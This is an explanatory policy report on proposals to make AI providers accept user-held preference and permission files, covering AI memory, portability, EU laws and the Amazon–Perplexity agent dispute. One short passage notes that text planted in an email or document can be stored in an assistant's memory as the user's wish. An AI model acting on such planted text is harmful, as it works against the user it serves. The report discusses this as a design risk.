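# Mandated interoperability as a means of user control over AI assistants

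## User-held preference and permission files, and the laws proposed as a model

Mandated interoperability is a legal requirement that a company make its systems work with those of others. Legislators have mostly used it to open markets. European banks have to work with payment apps they did not build, and makers of phone operating systems have to let rival products use functions once reserved for their own. Some people now want similar rules to benefit users of AI assistants, the general-purpose chatbots and agents such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Under this proposal, a user would write and keep a file that sets out how an assistant should behave and what it may do, and providers would have to accept it. Supporters point to three European laws, on payments, large platforms and digital identity, as models. People disagree about whether those laws fit the case, and much of the disagreement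 is about what each law requires.

### How users steer an assistant today

Providers currently store a user's instructions in several parts of the account. Some are on-off switches, such as ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone", which controls whether OpenAI may train its models on the user's chats. This switch is on by default for personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*.

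Custom instructions are a text box where users write standing guidance for an assistant. *Set custom instructions*, from the French company Mistral, gives "use metric units" as a typical entry. ChatGPT applies the text to every chat, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others.

App permissions matter once the user connects a calendar, a mailbox or a shop. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four options: ChatGPT can always ask, ask only before changing anything, read and take low-risk actions without asking, or take every supported action without asking. By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends an email, except in Auto mode, where an automated check identifies risky actions. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* warns that the check can miss some.

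AI memory is whatever an assistant stores about a user between conversations, whether the user stated it or the system inferred it. When OpenAI launched memory in April 2024, ChatGPT saved things mainly on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. Since April 2025, a background process has also compiled memories from past chats. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a stronger version, adds that the system now revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one.

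Users explicitly request few of the memories that assistants store. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), researchers searched users' messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "forget", and found that only 84 of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, about 4%, accompanied an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports nearly the same split in a larger set, with 95.36% of 7,051 updates made automatically. A keyword search will miss requests in unusual phrasing, but it would have to miss a great many to change this result.

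ChatGPT shows users a summary of what it remembers, but the summary leaves out some details and sources, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. To remove a fact for good, the user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where it came up, and any copy in a file or connected app. Claude's memory is easier to read. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users can see and edit a complete list organized by topic. But Anthropic stores the list on its servers and sets the rules for what goes into it.

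### What a user-held file would contain

A preference file is a document the user holds that sets out how an assistant should behave, such as its tone and language, facts to remember and topics to avoid. A permission file, also held by the user, lists what an assistant may and may not do, such as read a calendar, spend up to a limit or use chats for training. One document can contain both. The imaginary file below has eight lines, and the last column gives the nearest control in ChatGPT. Later sections also use this file.

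| Line | Text | Kind | Nearest ChatGPT control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer briefly | Preference | Custom instructions |
| 2 | Use metric units | Preference | Custom instructions |
| 3 | I am vegetarian | Preference | Custom instructions or memory |
| 4 | I have a heart condition | Preference | Custom instructions or memory |
| 5 | You may read my calendar | Permission | "Allow read actions" for the calendar app |
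| 6 | Never spend more than 50 euros without asking | Permission | None that takes an amount |
| 7 | Never write to my contacts unasked | Permission | "Allow read actions" for mail and messaging apps |
| 8 | Do not train on my chats | Permission | "Improve the model for everyone", switched off |

Most of the file's contents already have an equivalent setting somewhere in the account, but the 50-euro purchase limit does not. OpenAI counts purchases among the actions that may need extra review, but the user can only choose a prompt before any purchase or, where "Allow all actions" is offered, no prompt at all. The user can type the limit into custom instructions, but there it is only guidance for the model to weigh, whereas an approval prompt holds the action until somebody clicks.

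The single sentence on line 8 of the file corresponds to several controls in the account. Voice mode and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each have their own training switch. If a user who has opted out gives an answer a thumbs up, the whole conversation may still be released for training. OpenAI also reserves the right to use sessions in Daybreak, an access programme for sensitive security work, regardless of the main switch's setting.

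Providers treat line 4 differently. ChatGPT may well store it. Claude stores nothing about health, religion or politics by default, but users can turn these topics on. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as a reason to do so. Claude will not save some facts, including criminal history and immigration status, even on request. A law requiring providers to accept users' files would therefore conflict with restrictions that some providers adopted to protect users.

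### Why people want to hold the file themselves

The usual reasons are lock-in, control and privacy, and the case for each is of uneven strength.

A short file does little by itself to reduce lock-in, because a user can retype eight lines in a minute. A user who leaves an assistant loses the memory it has built up over months. New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, by Matt Steinberg and Prem Trivedi of its Open Technology Institute, describes a "context flywheel" in which an agent serves a person better, and becomes harder to leave, the more it collects about them. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) similarly proposes that stored memory raises switching costs and concentrates the market, and that strong portability rights and common standards weaken the effect. Both works make arguments without measuring anything. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer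 AI Assistant Market* (2026), based on a user survey, leaves open whether people who stay with one assistant are locked in or simply think it is the best.

The argument from control is about the picture an assistant forms of its user. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) introduces the term "relational schema lock-in" for cases where an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a person override their current request. The person is locked in to an old version of themselves, not to a provider. If the standing instructions are in a document the user wrote, the user at least knows what they are and can change them.

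A file the user holds can still do the same damage as a memory the provider holds. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes how assistants apply stored preferences such as "keep it brief" to questions the user did not have in mind. In one of its tests, two models picked an option for the user without explaining the trade-off in 0% of answers when their memory was neutral, and in 80–95% after the researchers planted a preference. Lines 1 and 4 of the example could conflict in the same way if someone with a heart condition asks which cold remedy to buy and the brief answer omits the warning.

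Assistants write memory from whatever they read, so someone can plant a single line in an email or document that ends up stored as the user's own wish. A user-held file that only the user can edit might prevent this, provided the assistant does not keep a second memory alongside it.

People say they care about their data but do little to protect it. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* reports a survey in which whether users knew a platform's training policy explained this gap better than indifference did. If that is right, line 8 would be useful because users could state their privacy preference once instead of learning each provider's defaults.

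Some proposals go much further than eight lines. Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues (2025), in *Data Portability Revisited*, argue that current rights mainly serve the companies that hold the data. They want each person to gather their data in a secure space they control, with AI applications running on top of it. Paulius Jurcys, one of the four, co-founded the personal-data company Prifina. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) calls for a "user-governed layer of context" that moves between tools and that people share selectively, depending on who is asking and why.

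### Portability, interoperability and four duties

Data portability is the ability to take one's data out of a service, or have it sent to another, in a machine-readable form. The transfer happens once, as when someone downloads ten years of photographs from one service and uploads them to another.

Interoperability is the ability of separate systems to work together continuously. Horizontal interoperability is between rivals, as when a Gmail user writes to an Outlook user. Vertical interoperability is between a platform and the services on top of it, as when one company's fitness watch works with another company's phone.

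"Opening up" can mean at least four different legal duties:

- A duty to export obliges a company to hand data out. A doctor's practice in the EU has to give patients a copy of their records when they ask.
- A duty to give access obliges it to let others use its system. Carmakers have to let independent garages read a car's diagnostic data.
- A duty to accept obliges it to take in what the user brings. A Lisbon pharmacy has to recognise a prescription from a doctor in Warsaw.
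- A duty to obey obliges it to act as the user instructs. A company has to stop sending someone advertising once that person objects.

A duty to accept a file is separate from a duty to obey it, as the pharmacy example shows. A pharmacist has to treat a foreign prescription as valid but, where national rules allow, may still refuse on ethical grounds to dispense the drug. Similarly, an AI provider with only a duty to accept would have to read the example file but could then disregard line 6. That might be tolerable for the preference lines, since an assistant that has read "use metric units" has little reason to ignore it, but the permission lines are much less useful without a duty to obey.

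Users can already export their preferences from some assistants, but other providers don't have to accept them. Suppose the owner of the example file leaves ChatGPT. If they have a personal account, they can request an export, which includes their custom instructions. A user leaving Claude does at least as well, because Anthropic includes all memory data in its exports. Both users then have everything that portability promises, but the next provider may offer a way to import the file, cut it to fit a character limit, or ignore it. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* explains how to bring memory over from a rival, but Anthropic describes the feature as experimental and is free to withdraw it.

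The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people a right to have their data moved from one provider to another. The duty falls on the provider that has the data, and the new provider has no obligation to accept it.

### The three laws

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), from 2015, requires banks to let licensed third parties read a customer's account or start a payment from it if the customer has authorised them. This is mainly a duty to give access, but it also requires banks to follow some instructions, because a bank must treat a payment order that arrives through a third party's app like one from the customer directly.

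The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 places fixed duties on "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated for one or more named services. Article 6(7) requires them to give rival services free and effective interoperability with the same operating-system features that their own products use. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (Scott Morton, 2026) explains how the Commission's draft measures of April 2026 apply this to assistants. Google would have to let competitors use the Android functions it now reserves for Gemini, including the home-button shortcut and access to data stored on the phone. The duty is owed to rival providers, and users get a wider choice of assistants but no tool for directing the one they choose.

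The revised eIDAS Regulation of 2024 requires every EU member state to provide an identity wallet, a phone app where a person can hold an official identity and certified attributes such as a diploma. Certain services, including banks and very large online platforms, must accept the wallet from users who choose to identify themselves with it. In form, this is the nearest thing in EU law to a file that the user keeps and the provider must accept. However, the service receives a certified fact in a prescribed format, such as a date of birth, and has no duty to treat the user any differently after letting them in.

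## The case for a legal duty to accept users' files

Supporters of a mandate argue from both competition and control. The competition argument is that an assistant that knows its users well is hard to leave, so the law should make leaving easier. The control argument applies even to people who never intend to switch. Advocates often treat the two as one argument, although each supports different legal duties.

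### The competition argument

The argument has four steps:

1. The context an assistant stores about a user raises the cost of leaving.
2. Providers profit from that cost and will not remove it unasked.
3. The law has overcome the same incentive in banking and on phones.
4. The law can therefore overcome it for assistants.

In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) writes that a network becomes more useful as more people join, whereas an AI assistant becomes more useful as it learns more about one person. He thinks this makes memory the most powerful form of lock-in so far. For example, he takes his own complex tasks to the assistant with which he has the longest history. Bendinelli (2025), who works with the digital rights group Data Rights, makes a similar point about ChatGPT's memory in *Can the Digital Markets Act Free Users' Data in the AI Age?*

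Neither measures how hard it is to switch. Brcic leaves that to future work and suggests timing how long people take to become equally productive on a new platform. In *Your State Government Has a Friend Request Pending*, Stout (2026), a critic of these mandates, doubts that users are locked in, since they routinely have accounts on several services. He was writing about social media, and his point is weaker for assistants, because someone who divides their conversations between two assistants gives each less to learn from.

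Economic theory gives some support to the claim about incentives. Chen, Qin and Lin (2026), in *Beyond Provenance*, model a memory produced jointly by a person's feedback and a platform's engineering. In the model, the platform does best when the memory is hard to move and users give it little attention. Those conditions prevent users from taking control, and no incumbent offers portability voluntarily.

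Providers have behaved somewhat better than the model predicts. When Bendinelli wrote in December 2025, most chatbots offered some form of export and none allowed import. By September 2026, Claude allowed both and Google had published guidance on bringing chat histories into Gemini, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026). The Initiative, which promotes portability, still called progress "inconsistent and very incomplete", but no law had required Anthropic or Google to accept a rival's data.

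The likely explanation is that importing data wins customers, while exporting it helps them leave. Providers therefore need more legal pressure to export data than to import it, at least when the imported data doesn't work against their interests. They have every reason to accept "use metric units" from a new user, but less reason to accept line 8 of the example file, "Do not train on my chats", because each user who brings it reduces the data they can train on.

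Scott Morton, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, is the main advocate of the claim that law can overcome the incentive on phones. She argues that Google is reserving Android features for Gemini much as it once bought default placement for its search engine. American and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to discipline Google in search, with little success, and she concludes that preventing a monopoly is far easier than undoing one. Because the Android measures were still a draft when she wrote in July 2026, her paper shows that regulators can specify access in detail, but not that doing so changes the market.

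In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) cite the US open banking API standard as a model for building security into shared AI memory. The comparison is limited because a bank balance means the same thing in any app, while a memory such as "prefers short answers" may affect each model differently. Stout objects that a chat transcript loses its value away from the model that produced it. Bendinelli addresses a narrower version of the problem, observing that prompts and memories are mostly plain text, which is easy to format and share.

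The comparison also supports a different duty from the one proposed. PSD2 and Article 6(7) of the DMA bind the company that already has the customer, whether a bank or the maker of a phone's operating system. The equivalent for assistants would require OpenAI to release a user's memory to a rival, but it would not require the rival to accept it, because a rival trying to win customers presumably wants it.

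Portability could also have a long-term drawback. In Chen and colleagues' model, it gives more services access to existing memories but shrinks the stock of memory over time, because each new use exposes the person described and gives them less reason to keep the memory accurate. This result is theoretical, and it matters less for a short file that people write and share only where they choose.

### Enforcing existing rules or amending them

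The European Commission asked for views on AI and the DMA in August 2025. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) groups the answers into three positions. Many respondents wanted strict enforcement of the current rules, and a large number wanted to amend them. A smaller group, including gatekeepers, urged caution.

Those who favoured enforcement thought the DMA could already deal with most problems that gatekeepers' AI services raise. They emphasised Article 6(7), which opens operating systems to rivals, and Article 6(11), which gives rival search engines access to Google's search data. BEREC (2025), the body of European telecoms regulators, also expected users to benefit from Article 6(3), on default settings, and Article 6(9), on data portability. It thought some other articles would need redrafting.

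In its resolution *Enforcement of the Digital Markets Act* (30 April 2026), the European Parliament urged the Commission to prioritise interoperability and portability and to prevent new forms of lock-in around AI. It advised against reopening the Act's scope unless enforcement gaps or major market changes clearly justified it.

Strict enforcement would help the owner of the example file with line 5, "You may read my calendar", because a rival assistant on an Android phone could reach the same calendar data as Gemini. It would help less with ChatGPT's memory, because Article 6(9) requires gatekeepers to provide continuous, real-time portability only for designated services. Bendinelli noted that the Commission had not designated any AI assistant when he wrote.

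Some of those who wanted amendments proposed a new DMA category for generative AI, covering models and chatbots. Others wanted to extend the definition of a search engine to include AI services. Some respondents also asked for the data-sharing duties to cover the transfer of chatbot chat history. The staff document does not give their names or number. Their proposal would require providers to export chat history but not to accept it from other services.

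The Commission decided that broad amendments were premature and plans its next review for 2029. It is considering whether to designate some AI services as virtual assistants, a category already in the DMA. Designation would make Article 6(9) apply to them, giving supporters of amendment part of what they want through enforcement of the existing law.

The consultation is a poor guide to public opinion. Of its 97 respondents, ten were end users and six were civil society organisations. About 35% declared a link to a gatekeeper, though this could be something as ordinary as a software licence.

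### The control argument

Someone who has used ChatGPT for years and plans to stay gets little from easier switching, but may still want a file they can inspect, edit and withdraw. In *We need to control personal AI data*, published by Tech Policy Press, Chris Riley of the Data Transfer Initiative writes that the most important issue in technology policy is whether people have a fundamental right to control the personal data that adapts an AI system to them after its training.

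Fenwick and colleagues object that European law treats data as separate from the person. Companies move it between their own stores, and the individual's control is often illusory. They contrast this with how people protect valuable possessions, by locking them up at home or leaving them with a bank. Brcic worries that a provider or an attacker could subtly rewrite what an assistant remembers about someone's preferences or values. He wants the law to require providers to show users what is in memory, how they use it and how it has changed.

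Users can inspect a file they hold without the provider's help, but editing it gives them control over the assistant only if the assistant reads the new version. If a user lowers a spending limit from 50 euros to 20 and the assistant keeps using the old copy, the change has no effect.

Letting users withdraw information requires still more from the provider. Suppose a user deletes "I have a heart condition" from the file after the assistant has copied it into its own memory. The information can stay there unless the law requires the provider to erase it. The control argument therefore needs a duty to accept the current file and a duty to follow it, including any deletions. A right to export provides neither, because editing a downloaded copy changes nothing in the account.

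Providers could reply that a good settings page does the same job. That is largely true for someone with one assistant, and Claude's editable list of memories already does part of the job. A file has a clearer advantage for people who use several assistants, because they can make each change only once. Legal ownership of the file would not be enough alone. Chen and colleagues find that giving people ownership of their memory changes little if it remains hard to move and easy to overlook.

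The control argument also covers more companies than the concern about lock-in, which is greatest for the largest firms. The DMA binds only gatekeepers, but users have the same interest in controlling an assistant from a small start-up. The control argument therefore supports a rule for every provider, more like privacy law than the DMA.

### Which duties the advocates want

Most advocates, including several who argue on grounds of user control, ask for export or access. A week after his article on control, for example, Riley set out five principles in the Data Transfer Initiative's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025). He argues that users should be able to download their personal data from AI services or have it sent directly to another one, in a documented, machine-readable format. He excludes training data and model weights. These principles would help users switch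 services, but they would not require an assistant to follow the user's own file.

Consumer groups, small businesses and civil society also treated interoperability as a priority in the wider consultation on the DMA, which drew 290 contributions. The Commission's summary includes calls for stronger duties covering operating systems, messaging and new AI functions, but it does not identify the groups.

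American state legislators have written the most detailed proposals. Utah passed a "digital choice" law for social media in 2025, and bills in other states then extended the idea to AI. Virginia's bill covered prompts, chat histories, uploaded files and the model's inferences about the user. It passed the state Senate 40–0 in February 2026, according to Stout, but BillTrack50's *VA SB85* (2026) lists it as dead by 14 March. California's AB 2169, from Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, covered similar data, but a committee held it in May, according to CalMatters' *AB 2169* (2026). South Dakota's bill became law in March but covers only social media companies.

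The Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to data privacy, portability, and interoperability* (2026), a bill from February, would require AI companies to hand over users' data, explicitly including "preferences", within five business days of a request. They would also have to open an interface through which users could share that data with other AI systems, with continuous updates. But the bill does not require the receiving AI company to use any of the data, and it expressly says that social media companies need not use what they receive. It also defines a "user" as someone who uses a social media service, so a person who uses only a chatbot might have no rights under it.

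Moure and colleagues come closer to proposing a duty to accept. They propose a hub that would store a user's conversations and summaries and let any AI app read from and write to it. If such services fail to catch on, they suggest penalties for companies that lock in user context. One option is to treat forcing users onto a vendor's own memory system as illegal tying, the antitrust term for making customers take one product to get another. A provider would then have to let users connect a memory kept elsewhere.

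Brcic writes that "exports/imports should be imposed on platforms" and imagines users bringing a memory that does not belong to the provider. But he gives this demand only half a sentence, in a passage about future technical research, and does not say what a provider would have to do with an imported memory.

| Advocate | Role | Export | Access | Accept | Obey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bendinelli | Digital rights advocate | Yes, continuously | No | No | No |
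| Data Transfer Initiative | Portability group | Yes | No | No | Deletion only |
| Scott Morton | Economist | No | Yes | No | No |
| BEREC | Telecoms regulators | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| European Parliament | Legislators | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kentucky General Assembly bill | Legislators | Yes | Yes | No | Deletion only |
| Fenwick and colleagues | Mostly legal academics | Yes | No | No | No |
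| Moure and colleagues | Researchers | Yes | Yes | Through tying law, if needed | No |
| Brcic | Academic | Yes | No | Yes | Deletion and correction |

None of these advocates asks for a general duty to obey users. The only instructions any of them would make binding on providers are to delete or correct stored data, so an assistant could comply with all of these proposals and still spend more than 50 euros without asking.

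## The case for voluntary standards, for caution, and for a right to delegate

Instead of a mandate to accept users' files, some people want companies to agree on shared tools, and some want lawmakers to wait. Others propose a right to delegate, which would protect an AI agent when its user sends it into an account they already have, such as one with a shop.

### Shared tools instead of a law

The five principles that the Data Transfer Initiative published in August 2025 are a voluntary approach. The first two cover the export of a user's personal data, including whatever a service uses to customise its behaviour. The other three are about how services deal with one another:

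- Transfers follow an open technical specification, and services allow them on a reciprocal basis.
- AI services communicate with other services through open protocols and do not put unduly restrictive terms on their data interfaces.
- When data goes directly from one provider to another, each vets the other's privacy and security, and both confirm who the user is.

Reciprocity would make companies more willing to export, because a company that wants to import would have to export as well. This works only if the company wants what the others have, so it would do little for the training opt-out on line 8 of the example file.

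Riley also thinks AI has made transfers easier. Moving photographs between two ordinary services requires adapters, pieces of code that translate each company's format into a shared one. An AI service may be able to interpret data in any format. If so, there is less need for a law that prescribes one.

Riley (2025), in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, describes the AI market as fairly open for now. Users can usually download their conversations, and the main services are adopting shared protocols such as MCP, a common way of connecting assistants to outside tools and data. He writes that regulators "should and will get involved" if services begin to lock up data, but he hopes that widely used tools will make burdensome regulation unnecessary.

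He does not say how much locking up would be enough, or who would measure it. If Scott Morton is right that preventing a monopoly is far easier than undoing one, a regulator who waits for clear evidence may act too late.

Critics can also point out that the Initiative's founding partners, Apple, Google and Meta, all have assistants of their own. The principles don't obviously benefit these companies, since Google would have to let Gemini's users leave with their data. But a company that ignores the principles faces no penalty, and a year later the Initiative itself still called progress very incomplete.

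### Waiting

The people who urged caution in the European Commission's AI consultation argued that AI companies compete hard and that the sector lacks the structural problems of other digital services. Several also thought that AI services were too new for any intervention.

The argument about competition is the weaker of the two. The Commission replied that several layers of the AI industry already show strong economies of scale, network effects and vertical integration, like other digital markets. It has also opened an antitrust case over a Meta policy that keeps other companies' AI assistants off WhatsApp. Advocates of caution could answer that ordinary competition law is dealing with this case without a new mandate.

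The argument about timing is stronger. A law drafted in spring 2024 to make ChatGPT's "saved memories" portable would have missed much of what the system was compiling by itself a year later. A short text file of preferences should stay useful longer, because people will probably still want brief answers and spending limits whatever system they use.

The DMA's thresholds already build in some delay. A service normally qualifies only if it has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. Some respondents thought three years was too slow for AI. No company has yet notified the Commission of a virtual assistant that meets the thresholds, though the Commission can also designate a service on other grounds.

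The case for caution also rests on cost, innovation and demand. In the Commission's review, one gatekeeper complained that the DMA's reports on consumer profiling are burdensome and may overlap with other EU rules. A duty to accept files would also bring engineering costs, which would vary from one line of a file to the next. A provider can accept "use metric units" by copying it into the custom instructions, but to enforce a 50-euro limit, it has to build a check outside the model that reads the price before each purchase. The cost objection is stronger against a rule that covers every provider, which is the kind the control argument supports, because a start-up would have to build the same check as Google.

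The worry about innovation is that a company will invest less in a feature if it has to share the benefits. Nobody has tested this for AI memory.

The best evidence on consumer demand for interoperability comes from social networks. The DMA requires the largest messaging services to work with smaller ones, and the Commission had to consider extending that duty to social networks. It commissioned a study, completed in December 2025, that included a consumer survey in all 27 member states. The study found that interoperability was technically feasible, with varying difficulty, but that demand was mixed. Consumers were more interested in adding outside services to a network than in connecting one network to another. The Commission decided that an extension would be premature.

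However, people do use a control when a company puts it in front of them. The DMA requires gatekeepers to ask users before combining their data across services. For some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refuse, and in some cases up to 90% do. Many people therefore have a preference about their data, but they might not write it down, because writing a file takes more thought than clicking "no".

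### A right to delegate

In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should decide whether someone who may buy socks from an online shop by hand may have an AI agent buy them instead. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated agent use the account on their behalf. The account remains the user's, and the user can withdraw the authority at any time. The agent can do only what the user has authorised and could do by hand. The right covers only how someone uses an account, so it does not entitle anyone to have one.

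Delegation differs from portability and interoperability, so a shop could comply with every portability rule and still ban agents. Under portability, the customer downloads three years of orders from the shop and takes them to a competitor. Under interoperability, the shop opens an API through which a price-comparison app can check its stock, and the app's maker deals with the shop in its own name. Under delegation, the agent uses the customer's account to buy the socks. No data has to move to another shop, and the shop doesn't have to build an API.

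Zhang and Xu compare ways of allocating this control in a model with a user, an agent company and a platform. Each party first makes investments that are hard to recover. The user sets up tasks and learns to supervise them, the agent company adapts its product to the platform, and the platform maintains its site and fraud checks. They then bargain over the value they create together.

The model divides that value by the Shapley value, a standard formula that gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join. Write V for the value when all three cooperate, net of any harm the agent causes, and UP, AP and UA for what each pair could achieve without the third. The platform's share is then:

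(2V + UP + AP − 2UA) / 6

The user's share is (2V + UA + UP − 2AP) / 6, and the agent company's is (2V + UA + AP − 2UP) / 6. The legal rule changes only UA, the value that the user and the agent can create if the platform refuses to cooperate. UA is zero under "Platform Control", where the platform can block the agent, and positive under "User Control", where the law protects the agent.

In an example with invented numbers, cooperation is worth 120 euros a year, UP 60 and AP 30. UA is worth 60 if the law protects the agent.

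| Party | Share if the shop can block the agent | Share if the law protects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| User | 40 euros | 50 euros |
| Agent company | 25 euros | 35 euros |
| Shop | 55 euros | 35 euros |

The total is the same, but 20 euros move from the shop to the other two. The larger effect is on earlier investment. An agent company will spend less on adapting to the shop if it expects the shop to threaten a block afterwards, and users will put less work into setting up tasks. Economists call this hold-up. Zhang and Xu prove that, under their assumptions, users and agent companies invest no more under Platform Control than under User Control, and usually less.

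Under User Control, agents can leak data, overload a site or help fraudsters, and the agent company receives only a third of the benefit when it reduces such harm. Zhang and Xu therefore propose "Certified Delegation". An agent must show that the user authorised it and can revoke that authority, keep records that others can audit, respect limits on how often it contacts the site, collect little data and control its risks. The platform can block an agent that does not meet these requirements, but cannot refuse one that does merely because it is automated. In their simulations, this regime loses less value than either of the others, but the parameters are illustrative, not estimated from a real market.

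The equations in Zhang and Xu's model support the investment argument better than the safety argument. As Zhang and Xu acknowledge, a single variable represents both the agent's capability and its safety. Protecting the agent raises investment in it, which in the equations also lowers risk. The agent company's share of the benefit from reducing harm is also a third under both regimes. Comparing the two simple regimes therefore gives no safety reason to let platforms block agents, and the safety argument has to rest on evidence about actual agents.

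The model also assumes that UA does not depend on the platform's investment. In practice, an uninvited agent still uses the shop's catalogue, website and fraud checks. If a better website made the uninvited agent more valuable, the shop would have a reason to invest less, because UA is subtracted in the platform's share. The model therefore leaves out the worry about innovation that supporters of caution have.

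Certified Delegation resembles PSD2, under which a bank must admit a licensed company that the customer has authorised. It also comes closer than most proposals to making an assistant follow a permission file. An agent that ignored "Never spend more than 50 euros without asking" would exceed its authority and lose its protection. But the shop would have to detect this, and it sees the purchase but not the file and has little reason to turn away a sale.

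Zhang and Xu do not think one rule suits every service. A shopping agent mainly affects the shopper and the shop, and their example is the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity. An agent in a messaging account, however, reads what other people wrote and may reply to them. Their example here is the dispute between the Chinese messaging app WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao.

### Amazon and Perplexity

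In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant. If a user asks it to buy something on Amazon, the assistant works in the user's account. It takes screenshots of the page, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

Before the release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) said that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add an item to an existing delivery. It also said that Perplexity's terms allowed it to collect passwords and payment details, and that Comet evaded identification. Amazon's court complaint, quoted by Educated Guesswork, alleged that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome.

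Perplexity replied on its blog that login details stay on the user's device and that Amazon was more interested in showing people ads than in making shopping easier (Digital Commerce 360, 2025).

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a judge granted a preliminary injunction. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on an earlier case against Power Ventures, a company that had continued to act on Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the injunction never took effect because higher courts paused it during the appeal.

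In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside on 4 August. The judges reasoned that the law punishes a person who gains entry to a computer, and that Comet's assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so the user is the one who enters Amazon's system. The judges added that Amazon's reading of the law might make ordinary shoppers criminally liable for helping. They found the evidence of security risk limited, because only one of the examples they examined involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon. They also wrote that an injunction would "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", so the argument about innovation counted against the platform.

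The ruling is narrow. It depends on how Comet works, and it might not protect an agent that contacts Amazon directly from its provider's servers. The court also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. A US software trade association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling creates "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court rejected the request on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

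Amazon then relied on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. The next day it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At that point, a US user could probably send Comet to Amazon without breaking the hacking laws, but Amazon could still try to keep agents out.

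Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that lists restaurants on its own marketplace better than it fits an agent acting for one customer in that customer's account. Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is more reasonable, but identification also lets Amazon block them. Certified Delegation would solve this problem by guaranteeing entry to agents that identify themselves and meet the standard. Meta might find that rule awkward, since it wants Muse to have access to Amazon but wants to keep rival assistants off WhatsApp.

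### Five questions that divide the positions

1. **Do the existing duties resemble the proposed one?** Supporters of a mandate treat banks and phones as precedents. If those laws make companies open a system to competitors but never make them follow a customer's instructions, even a good record would say little about permission files.
2. **Would people use it?** Those who favour caution doubt it. Low use would weaken the competition argument most, because a rule that few people use is unlikely to change a market. The control argument could survive if a minority cared a great deal.
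3. **What does it cost in security?** Amazon and Perplexity disagree about this directly. The larger the risk, the stronger the case for certifying agents or letting platforms refuse them.
4. **Can firms hollow it out?** A company can comply on paper and still make a feature too awkward to use. If regulators cannot prevent this, a mandate may achieve no more than the voluntary principles, at a higher cost.
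5. **Does a file keep its meaning between assistants?** Riley expects AI services to make sense of data in any format. But if two assistants read "Answer briefly" differently, a duty to accept the file would not give the user the same control over both.

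## How PSD2 makes banks admit the apps their customers authorise

PSD2 requires a bank to open its customers' accounts to companies that it did not choose, has no contract with and cannot charge. PSD2, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), covers two services. An account information service collects a customer's balances and transactions, often from several banks, as a budgeting app does. A payment initiation service starts a payment from the customer's account, so a shopper can pay by bank transfer instead of card. Customers have a right to use both services, but only with payment accounts they can access online.

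### One request from start to finish

Suppose Ana, who lives in Madrid and has accounts at two Spanish banks, wants to use a budgeting app from a company in Vilnius. The company must first register with Lithuania's financial supervisor. Because it only reads accounts, it needs professional indemnity insurance or a similar guarantee, but no minimum capital. If it also started payments, it would need a full licence and at least 50,000 euros in capital. Once the Lithuanian supervisor notifies its Spanish counterpart, the company can operate in Spain without a Spanish licence.

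The company then obtains a digital certificate from a certification firm that a public authority supervises. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets the technical rules, requires the certificate to state the company's authorisation number, the services it may provide and the name of its supervisor. The app presents the certificate each time it connects, so the bank's computers can admit it even if nobody at the bank has heard of the company.

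Ana chooses which accounts the app may read and consents to its access. The app then usually sends her to each bank's own login page, where the bank confirms who she is through strong customer authentication. This requires at least two of three things: something only she knows, such as a password; something only she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as her fingerprint. The checks must be independent, so a thief who learns her password still can't get in without her phone or fingerprint. The bank is not allowed to make her confirm her consent to the app again.

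Each bank now has to give the app the account information that Ana can see in her online banking, apart from sensitive data such as login details. The app can fetch this information whenever she asks, and up to four times a day when she isn't using the app. It may access only the accounts she chose and use the data only for the service she requested.

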